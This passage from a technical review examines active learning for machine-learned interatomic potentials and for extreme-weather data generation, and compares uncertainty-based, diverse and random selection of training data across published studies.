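Chepkasov and colleagues put the total needed to correct both kinds of failure at roughly 300 to 330 further DFT calculations. That is a modest number, but the result covers only the conditions Kang and colleagues explored. They recommend running the loop again for a new temperature or pressure, or after adding impurities. The DFT simulations were also too short to measure how often defects form in copper iodide, so the rate is less certain than whether they form. To check rates, the researchers treated one trained potential as the truth and found that the loop reproduced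 its behaviour.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained potential during a simulation

Rensmeyer and colleagues apply the on-the-fly loop to pretrained potentials. Their Bayesian method samples eight sets of parameters and measures uncertainty by how much their predictions disagree. The user sets the largest acceptable energy error, K. At each step, the program estimates the probability that the error exceeds K and runs DFT if that probability is above 5%. It then draws new sets of parameters that take the new label into account.

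Rensmeyer and colleagues assume at the start that the disagreement understates the error, so that the program doesn't collect too few labels when the model is overconfident. As DFT results arrive, the program compares them with the model's predictions and adjusts how much it corrects for this. The researchers tested the method on an ethanol molecule, on LaMnO₃, which changes its crystal structure at about 750 K, and on protons moving through CaZrS₃.

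| System | Error allowed (eV) | DFT calculations | Error before (eV) | Error after (eV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethanol, 300 K | 0.02 | 65 | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| LaMnO₃, 300 and 800 K | 0.26 | Fewer than 100 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| CaZrS₃, 1,500 K | 0.22 | 285 | 0.48 | 0.09 |

The errors are in the total energy of all the atoms. The CaZrS₃ errors come from configurations that the loop sent to DFT, and the others come from configurations that the researchers sampled separately.

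In ethanol, the rare events are rotations between the molecule's three stable shapes. Rotations between two of these shapes took up about 5% of the first three picoseconds but received 16% of the DFT calculations, about three times their share of the time. That 16% was only ten calculations. In CaZrS₃ the preference was weaker but rests on more data. The loop called DFT 56% more often around proton jumps than at other times. In a cell of about 160 atoms, ordinary vibrations also contribute to the total uncertainty and can partly hide the signal from a single jumping proton.

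Fine-tuning also corrected the simulated behaviour of the materials. MACE-MP-0 produced the high-temperature structure of LaMnO₃ even at 300 K, while the fine-tuned model produced the right structure at both temperatures. In the original model's simulations of CaZrS₃, protons were far too mobile and jumped between sulfur atoms that were too far apart. With an allowed error of 0.65 electronvolts, the loop needed only 31 DFT calculations and removed most of the excess mobility, but the protons still jumped from slightly too far away. Only the stricter setting in the table gave a jump distance that closely matched DFT.

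The method has two weaknesses for rare events. In LaMnO₃, some configurations had large errors despite low uncertainty, so the 5% rule does not limit the error for every configuration. The simulations were also unbiased, and the method can only favour transitions that occur in them. A natural next step would be to combine it with metadynamics or an uncertainty bias to reach events that do not happen within a few picoseconds.

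### Producing extreme weather for training

Weather researchers face the same search problem, because a physics-based model can produce unprecedented heatwaves but rarely does. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) made such a model produce them more often in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*. They ran 400 parallel summers in PlaSim, a fairly simple climate model. At regular intervals, an AI model trained on 100 years of PlaSim data forecast how hot each simulation would become by early August. The algorithm then copied the simulations forecast to reach extreme heat and ended some of the others. It tracks the copying, so it can still calculate how rare each heatwave would be without intervention.

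The 400 simulations gave accurate estimates for week-long heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years, the limit of the reference data. An ordinary set of 400 was reliable only up to about once in 50 years. For events expected once in 10,000 years, the method typically needed about a hundredth of the computation, though by one measure the reduction for France was only about tenfold. When the researchers used the AI model alone to simulate the heatwaves, its estimates were wrong even for events expected every decade or so. The model could still rank simulations by how likely they were to reach extreme heat, so an inaccurate model can guide a search as long as a better one supplies the data.

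The algorithm selects for severity rather than uncertainty, so it may produce heatwaves that a forecasting model already predicts well. These heatwaves are also only as realistic as PlaSim, and Lancelin and colleagues did not test how well PlaSim's extremes match those of the real atmosphere.

Another approach starts from a real storm and looks for a small change that would have made it worse. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used NeuralGCM, a weather model that is partly physics-based and partly learned. They kept its parameters fixed and adjusted the starting weather by gradient descent to minimise

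J = (h − g)² + αᵢD + αₜN

Here h is the forecast height of the 1,000-hectopascal pressure surface at a chosen place, and g is an extremely low target for h. A deeper storm has a lower h. D measures how far the starting temperatures differ from the observed ones, and N penalises sudden changes in the first hour. The weights αᵢ and αₜ keep the starting state realistic.

Hurricane Fiona moved north to Canada in 2022. After 1,000 rounds of adjustment, the simulated storm turned west towards the United States, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012, and its central pressure fell to 919 hectopascals, compared with 940 for Sandy. None of 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar size came close to this result. The method is therefore more efficient than making random changes, but it doesn't give the probability of such a storm. NeuralGCM's grid was also far too coarse to represent the hurricane's core,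 and nobody knows how much this affected the result.

Generative models produce weather sequences directly, without running a simulation. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, trained one called StormGen on rainfall in southeast Texas, leaving out 96 periods with the longest and most intense storms, including Hurricane Harvey. Given the first hours of an omitted storm and a request for an extreme one, StormGen came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real storm's duration and its peak intensity in about a third of attempts. This doesn't contradict FourCastNet's failure on strong cyclones, because the request already specifies that the storm will be extreme. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) works backwards from an event such as the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, generating 1,000 different 66-hour sequences that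 end in it, though some may not be physically realistic.

A forecasting model trained on such sequences could learn the generative model's mistakes, because the generative model supplies both the weather situation and what happens next. DFT labels do not have this weakness. StormGen also produces only rainfall, while a global forecasting model needs wind, temperature and pressure as well.

None of these studies retrained a forecasting model on its synthetic extremes and tested the result. Lancelin and colleagues mention training AI models as a future use, Hakim and Agrawal list synthetic training data among possible applications, and Tsao and colleagues used their storms for flood planning. *Physics-Informed Diffusion Model for Generating Synthetic Extreme Rare Weather Events Data* (2026) aims to produce satellite images to train cyclone-detection programs rather than forecasting models.

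The only report of retraining comes from a press release that Smart Cities Dive carried in April 2026. It says researchers in Chicago and New York, including members of the teams behind the FourCastNet and Dubai studies, found that as few as five modelled extreme events can substantially improve an AI model's ability to predict gray swans. The finding is promising, but others can't assess it because the release does not name the model or the events, or give the size of the improvement. Sun and colleagues' cyclone experiment would make a good public test. Researchers could add a few synthetic Category 5 storms to the training set that lacks strong cyclones, then check whether the model still stops intensifying real Category 5 storms too early and whether it starts to exaggerate weaker ones.

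## Whether choosing data by uncertainty beats simpler methods

A successful active-learning run can be evidence that a model improves when developers add data on the cases it gets wrong. It can also be evidence that uncertainty finds those cases better than a simpler rule would. The crystal search by Chtchelkatchev and colleagues, for example, supports only the first claim, because they did not compare their selection with a random one.

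Adding the right data can help even without uncertainty estimates. Frames taken at regular intervals from a DFT simulation corrected the sulfur jump in molybdenum disulfide for four of five potentials. It is harder to tell whether choosing data by uncertainty works better than random selection or diverse selection, which spreads the labels over the candidates.

### What a fair comparison needs

Chepkasov and colleagues call for comparisons that use equal numbers of labels and change only the selection rule. The candidates, the starting model, the training method and the schedule of updates should stay the same. Otherwise, a better result might come from a better simulation or a better pretrained model. Researchers also need to repeat each run, because the initial labels, the order of the training data and any random draws affect the result.

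For rare events, the choice of test set can decide which rule wins. Suppose that 1% of the candidates lie near an energy barrier, but a selection rule makes them 30% of the labelled data. Training on this data halves the error near the barrier, from 100 to 50 millielectronvolts, and raises the error on ordinary configurations from 10 to 12. On a random sample of the candidates, the average error gets worse:

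before: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 10.9

after: 0.99 × 12 + 0.01 × 50 ≈ 12.4

On a test set split off from the labelled data, the average error falls from 37 to 23.4. Both tests use the same model. The error near the barrier has halved, but neither average shows this.

Chepkasov and colleagues call the underlying problem active-learning bias, citing Nair and Foppa (2026), in *A critical examination of active learning workflows in materials science*. Actively selected data are not a random sample of the cases that the model will meet in use, so a test on such data can make the model seem to generalise better than it does. If p(x) is how often a configuration occurs in use and q(x) is how often it occurs in the selected data, weighting the losses would remove the bias from the average:

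E_p[ℓ(x)] = E_q[(p(x)/q(x)) ℓ(x)]

In the example, each configuration near the barrier would get a weight of 0.01/0.30, or one-thirtieth. But this weighting would also remove most of the extra emphasis on rare events, which was the reason for selecting them. A more useful test measures the error on rare events and ordinary cases separately, using examples that the selection rule did not influence.

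### Lithium at its melting point

Podryabinkin and Shapeev reported needing far fewer DFT calculations to simulate liquid and solid lithium near the melting point, as Chepkasov and colleagues describe. They used the extrapolation grade to decide when to run DFT during a simulation of 128 atoms. With about 50 added calculations, the simulation ran for half a microsecond without failing. The baseline, which labelled a configuration every 100 steps, added 1,500 calculations, but its simulations still failed, after 150 picoseconds instead of 15.

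This is strong evidence against labelling at regular intervals. Most of the 1,500 labels probably added little information, because frames close together in a simulation are so similar. The test is also relevant to rare events, because one bad prediction among many ordinary ones can end a simulation. But the two methods used different numbers of labels, and the test didn't include random or diverse selection. Fifty varied configurations chosen in advance might also have worked well.

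*BLIPs* compared uncertainty with random selection more directly. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained potential with a Bayesian method and chose new structures either at random or by the variance of the predicted energies. Over three runs, selection by uncertainty gave lower errors, and the difference grew over successive rounds. Some of the improvement came from the Bayesian training, which beat ordinary fine-tuning even when the new structures were chosen at random. The researchers judged the models by their average energy and force errors on validation data, so it is unclear whether predictions of rare events improved.

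*A practical guide to machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) cites another comparison in which active learning gave a lower average error than random selection. It also suggests that biasing the simulation may be a more direct way to collect configurations unlike those already in the training data.

### Birds on the wrong background

Choosing data by uncertainty shows its clearest advantage in image recognition. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned image classifiers on Waterbirds, a set of edited photographs of land and water birds. In the training images, 95% of the birds appear on a matching background, so a model can score well by recognising water instead of the bird. In the test images, only half of the backgrounds match.

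The selection rule picked the images for which the model's highest predicted probability was lowest:

x_next = argminₓ maxᵧ p(y | x)

This rule needed one-fifth as many labels as random selection to reach the same accuracy. With the same number of labels, it was 11 percentage points more accurate overall and 25 points more accurate on birds with the wrong background, which it had picked far more often than chance would. The reduction in labels was smaller on three other tasks. Random selection needed 1.3 times as many labels for product reviews, 1.6 times for detecting people in photographs and 1.8 times for identifying animals in camera-trap images.

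When Tamkin and colleagues started from random parameters instead of pretrained ones, selection by uncertainty gave no benefit or made the model worse. It also failed to beat random selection on the camera-trap images for one model pretrained on a smaller set of images. Pretraining probably matters because pretrained models already represent the bird and the background as separate features. A linear classifier could distinguish the four combinations of bird and background much more easily using these models' internal features.

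A pretrained classifier that has learned both cues makes uncertain predictions on images where they conflict, and those are exactly the images it needs to be trained on. Uncertainty may not be high when an atom crosses an energy barrier, because several softened potentials can predict the same low energy. The images of mismatched birds were also already in the unlabelled data, whereas a simulation may never reach the top of a barrier.

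### Selection with a pretrained potential's own features

Varga-Umbrich, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Model Representations as Acquisition Signals for Active Learning of MLIPs*, tested whether a pretrained potential can guide its own fine-tuning on chemical reactions. They described each configuration x by how much the predicted energy would change if each of a chosen set of parameters changed slightly:

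φ(x) = ∇_θ E_θ(x)

The similarity k of two configurations is the cosine of the angle between their lists φ. If k is close to 1, a training step that changes the predicted energy of one also changes the other's, so labelling both is wasteful. From the similarity they computed a squared distance, d² = 2 − 2k, and selected configurations as follows:

1. Assign each candidate to the nearest configuration that is already labelled or chosen.
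2. Add up the squared distances within each group.
3. In the group with the largest total, choose the candidate farthest from the centre. Repeat until the batch is full.

This favours large groups that the labelled data cover poorly over isolated unusual examples. The researchers compared it with random selection and with a committee of three fine-tuned models on three collections of reactions. Each run started with 50 labels and added 150 in each of 20 rounds. The table gives each method's reduction, relative to random selection, in the rounds needed to reach the lowest root-mean-square error that both achieved. A negative number means the method needed more rounds.

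| Dataset | Pretrained features: energy | Pretrained features: force | Energy committee: energy | Energy committee: force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMechDB | 20% | 25% | −24% | 25% |
| RGD | 11% | 10% | 11% | 15% |
| Transition1x | 83% | 50% | 28% | 0% |
| Average | 38% | 28% | 5% | 13% |

The averages depend heavily on Transition1x, a dataset of configurations along reaction paths. Without it, the savings from pretrained features would be about 16% for energy and 18% for force. Measured by mean absolute error, the average saving was 27% for energy but only 8% for force, and two of the datasets showed no saving for force. Root-mean-square error gives large errors more weight than mean absolute error does, so the method seems to have corrected mainly the worst predictions. That is encouraging for rare events, although each result averages only two runs.

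A saving in labels can also look more impressive than the corresponding gain in accuracy. In a follow-up with the same set-up, Varga-Umbrich, Weller-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Force-Aware Neural Tangent Kernels for Scalable and Robust Active Learning of MLIPs*, report the errors after the final round. On Transition1x, the same features gave a force error only 8% below that of random selection. If the error falls with the number of labels N as N^(−1/4), an 8% lower error is equivalent to using

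1 − 0.92⁴ ≈ 28%

fewer labels. When more data reduce the error only slowly, even a small advantage can save many calculations.

The committees' results were erratic but sometimes good. In the follow-up, a committee that measured disagreement in forces had the lowest or joint lowest final root-mean-square force error on all three datasets. But by mean absolute error, committees did worse than random selection. They had probably chosen many extreme configurations. This would have made predictions better for those configurations and worse for ordinary ones, which a chemist who cares only about the extremes might accept.

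### Uncertainty with and without diversity

The selection rule behind the 38% and 28% figures measures how well the labelled data cover the candidates and does not estimate the size of errors, though the kernel results are often taken as evidence for selecting by uncertainty. In a smaller test, Varga-Umbrich and colleagues used the same similarities to compute a Gaussian-process variance and labelled the configurations with the highest values. This also beat random selection, on candidates from five reaction paths at a time. The test set contained 35 configurations from each path so that the paths with the most data would not dominate the result.

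The follow-up tested a much larger problem, using OC20, a dataset of molecules on catalyst surfaces, with 200,000 candidates and 1,250 new labels per round. Selecting the candidates with the highest variance no longer helped, giving errors at or near those of random selection on every test. Using variance only to shortlist 50,000 candidates and then applying the diverse rule beat random selection. The version that combined sensitivity to energies and forces had the lowest errors for familiar materials and for unfamiliar molecules and crystals. Committees did better than random selection but worse than every other method that included the diverse step.

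One possible reason is duplication. If two candidates have a similarity of 0.99 to each other and almost none to the labelled data, both have a variance close to 1. Once one of them has a label, the variance of the other falls to about

1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02

so labelling both gains very little. In the smaller test, the researchers recalculated the variance after each choice, which avoids this problem. For OC20, they scored all the candidates against the same labelled data. Variance also favours isolated configurations that may have little in common with anything the model will meet.

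Varga-Umbrich and colleagues also tested sets of candidates that over-represented some reactions or some parts of the reaction path. Selecting by features, whether learned or fixed in advance, generally gave steadier results than using committees. This matters because simulations nearly always over-represent stable states.

### When the training method matters more

In a test on silicon, choosing data by uncertainty gave a lower error than choosing it at random, but pretraining made a bigger difference. Liu and colleagues, in their tutorial on fine-tuning, used a committee to choose 5% of a dataset and trained a potential from scratch on it. Chepkasov and colleagues report that, on grain boundaries, defects and disordered structures unlike the training data, this potential's energy error was 8.3 millielectronvolts per atom, compared with 10.6 for one trained on a random 5%. Fine-tuning a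 pretrained model reduced the error to 3.9. Someone with a few hours to improve a silicon potential would therefore do better to start from a good pretrained model than to build a committee.

The best selection rule may also depend on whether the model is pretrained. Lee and colleagues, whose work Chepkasov and colleagues review, compared random selection with two rules for choosing diverse data on sodium electrolytes. One rule spread the labels evenly over the candidates. The other, the clustering rule that Varga-Umbrich and colleagues used, also accounted for what the existing data covered. They scored each potential by the R² between its predicted sodium diffusion and the results of DFT simulations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

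For models trained from scratch, the clustering rule raised R² from 0.48 to 0.70, while random selection and even coverage reached 0.59 to 0.60. For fine-tuned models, even coverage worked best. Fine-tuning on randomly selected data made the model less accurate than before, which Chepkasov and colleagues attribute to catastrophic forgetting. This may happen because random samples consist mostly of common configurations, so fine-tuning can worsen predictions for rarer ones without supplying examples to correct them.

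This test measures something close to a rare event, since diffusion depends on ions hopping over barriers. However, it compares random with diverse selection and doesn't test selection by uncertainty. It does show that a selection rule suited to training from scratch may be the wrong choice for fine-tuning.

### One diverse batch instead of 28 rounds

Selecting diverse training data can sometimes replace most of an active-learning loop. Qi and colleagues developed DIRECT, which Chepkasov and colleagues also describe. The method uses a pretrained potential to describe each candidate, reduces these descriptions to their main patterns of variation, groups similar candidates and samples from every group. It does not require repeated rounds or uncertainty estimates.

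For titanium hydrides, Qi and colleagues ran simulations with a pretrained potential to generate 274,000 candidates. DIRECT sorted them into 954 groups, which yielded 947 successful DFT calculations. A potential trained on these calculations had an average energy error only about 1 millielectronvolt per atom higher than that of a potential built with 2,077 configurations over 28 rounds of active learning. The potential trained on the DIRECT data also predicted the barriers to hydrogen diffusion in three crystal structures of titanium to within 0.03 electronvolts of experimental values.

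Diverse selection therefore covered this rare event well enough without any estimate of where the model was wrong. The result also depended on the pretrained potential, which generated and described the candidates. Its simulations evidently covered the configurations that matter for hydrogen diffusion, whereas simulations with MACE-MP-0 did not cover those that matter for the sulfur jump.

Diverse selection may reduce the number of active-learning rounds even when it does not eliminate them. Qi and colleagues applied active learning to a potential already trained with DIRECT. The potential needed no further rounds at 300 or 1,000 K, and five in the hardest cases, such as simulations at 3,000 K. Active learning from scratch took between 10 and 28 rounds.

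### Cases where random selection won

According to Chepkasov and colleagues, Nair and Foppa document at least one case in which random selection produced a better potential than active learning. *Active Learning Strategies for Efficient Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials Across Diverse Material Systems* (Khan, D'Souza and Choyal, 2026) gives a detailed example of a similar result, although its models are not really potentials. The models predict the energy of forming a compound from 17 summary numbers, such as average atomic mass and density, without using atomic positions or predicting forces.

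Khan and colleagues began with 30 labelled structures, added 15 at a time until they had 105, and repeated each test five times. Selection by committee disagreement gave a larger average error than random selection for carbon (0.278 against 0.262 electronvolts per atom) and for iron (0.251 against 0.233). The selection method made little difference for silicon. For compounds of titanium and oxygen, diverse selection reduced the error from 0.912 to 0.813.

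These differences are weaker evidence than they appear. Khan and colleagues made twelve comparisons with random selection, and none would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The titanium–oxygen models were also so inaccurate that always guessing the average energy of the test structures would have done better. Some inputs, including the band gap, normally come from DFT themselves, so the method would save few calculations in practice. The test sets were random samples, so the results provide little evidence about rare events. Still, the study is a useful warning that choosing data by committee disagreement can be worse than choosing it at random when the models are poor.

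Diverse selection can do worse than random selection too. *Dataset-aware entropy-maximized active learning for machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) describes simulations steered towards as wide a range of atomic surroundings as possible. With 800 training examples, the resulting potentials had energy errors 2.9 to 10.1 times lower than those trained on random frames, when tested on held-out data of the same kind. On a separate test set, the silicon and salt potentials did at least as well as those trained on random frames, but the carbon potential predicted forces and stresses less accurately.

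The same reversal can happen without active learning. In work reviewed by Chepkasov and colleagues, Zhou and Komsa trained models of a five-metal alloy on either random arrangements of the atoms or a systematic list of possible arrangements. With enough data, the models trained on random arrangements had lower errors on random test structures but failed badly on ordered ones, so testing only on random structures would have led to the wrong conclusion.

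### The comparisons side by side

The tests differ too much for a simple count of wins to mean anything. The table shows what each one compared.

| Study and system | Selection rule | Baseline | Label budget | Test | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podryabinkin and Shapeev, lithium | Extrapolation grade | Every 100th step | About 50 against 1,500 | Time until the simulation fails | Extrapolation grade |
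| Tamkin and colleagues, birds | Low confidence | Random | Equal | Half the birds on the wrong background | Low confidence |
| *BLIPs*, pretrained potential | Bayesian variance | Random | Equal in each round | Average error on validation data | Bayesian variance |
| Varga-Umbrich and colleagues, reactions | Diversity in pretrained features | Random and committee | 3,050 each | Random 20% of each dataset | Diversity |
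| Varga-Umbrich and colleagues, catalysts | Variance, then diversity | Random, committees and variance alone | 9,500 each | Familiar and unfamiliar materials | Variance, then diversity |
| Liu and colleagues, silicon | Committee | Random | 5% of the data each | Defects and disordered structures | Committee, but fine-tuning helped more |
| Lee and colleagues, sodium electrolytes | Two diverse rules | Random | Equal | Sodium diffusion | Depends on the training method |
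| Qi and colleagues, titanium hydrides | One diverse batch | 28 active rounds | 947 against 2,077 | Average energy error | Nearly equal |
| Khan and colleagues, four materials | Committee | Random and diverse | 105 each | Random 20% of the data | Random or diverse |

Waterbirds comes closest to a fair test of choosing data by uncertainty for rare cases. Among the tests on atoms, those on reactions had equal budgets and included configurations near transition states, but they measured errors on individual configurations, not energy barriers. The lithium and sodium tests measured behaviour in a simulation, but one had unequal budgets and the other did not include selection by uncertainty.

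The sulfur jump would suit the missing experiment. Researchers could generate one large set of candidates, fine-tune the same potential on 200, 600 and 2,000 labels chosen by each rule, repeat every run several times, and compare the predicted barriers with DFT. If the potential reproduced the DFT barrier with fewer labels when they were chosen by uncertainty than by diverse selection, that would be direct evidence for the second claim.

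### Why uncertain examples can be poor training data

High uncertainty may mean that a label would be informative, but it may also mean that the configuration is physically unrealistic. For example, most potentials give highly uncertain predictions when two atoms are almost on top of each other. If such configurations never occur at the temperatures of interest, labelling them uses up the budget and pushes the model to fit huge forces. Kang and colleagues' penalty on high predicted energies was meant to prevent this.

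A model may stay uncertain about some examples however many similar labelled ones it sees. The labels may be inconsistent, as with some magnetic materials, or the model may lack an input it needs to tell two cases apart. A rule that always picks the most uncertain examples can keep returning to these examples, while random selection picks them only as often as they occur. Tamkin and colleagues list noisy labels and examples that are too hard to learn among the reasons active learning has often disappointed with smaller models that were not pretrained.

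Even when each selected example is sensible, the training set as a whole can become unbalanced. This happened with carbon, where selecting for variety filled the training set with distorted structures. The researchers corrected this by replacing 20% of the examples with random frames with small forces, which required no further DFT calculations. A model trained on the new mixture predicted forces and stresses as well as one trained on random data, and it kept the low error in energy. For a rare event, a similar mixture would help the model describe both the barrier and the valleys on either side, where an error in either changes the predicted barrier height.

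### False lithium pairs

An active learning loop can also stop too early because the average error has stopped falling. Chepkasov and colleagues describe how Beiersdorfer and colleagues used committees to train two kinds of potential for a liquid battery electrolyte. The initial training seemed sufficient for both by the usual measures, but the potentials still caused lithium ions to form false pairs. Correcting this took several more rounds of active learning, with one kind of potential needing more rounds than the other.

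A few false pairs barely change the average error, but they can affect how lithium moves, which may be what the simulation is meant to study. A better rule would be to stop only when the distances between lithium ions agree with those from DFT.

This case supports the first claim, since more data did eventually correct the pairing. It is less clear that choosing data by uncertainty was an efficient way to find the right examples. Beiersdorfer and colleagues used the same kind of committee throughout, and they needed several extra rounds to correct an interaction that a chemist could have spotted in a plot of lithium distances.

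### Known and unknown events

If the rare event is known in advance, a simpler method than any of these rules is often available. Pretrained potentials are better at finding a path than at predicting its energy, so a chemist can use one to find the path, label configurations along it with DFT and fine-tune on those. Training on configurations along the path worked for the sulfur jump in Hänseroth and Dreßler's tests. If the potential's path is wrong, the chemist will see this from the DFT forces and can correct the path and repeat the process.

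Choosing data by uncertainty is more useful when nobody knows what to look for, as with the defect in copper iodide. Even then, the evidence favours using a pretrained potential's features to choose a diverse first batch, then selecting by uncertainty in later rounds, while still requiring diversity to prevent duplicates. Keeping some ordinary configurations in the training data guards against the imbalance seen in carbon. The repeated rounds of selection also need a search that can reach unfamiliar states, such as a biased simulation.
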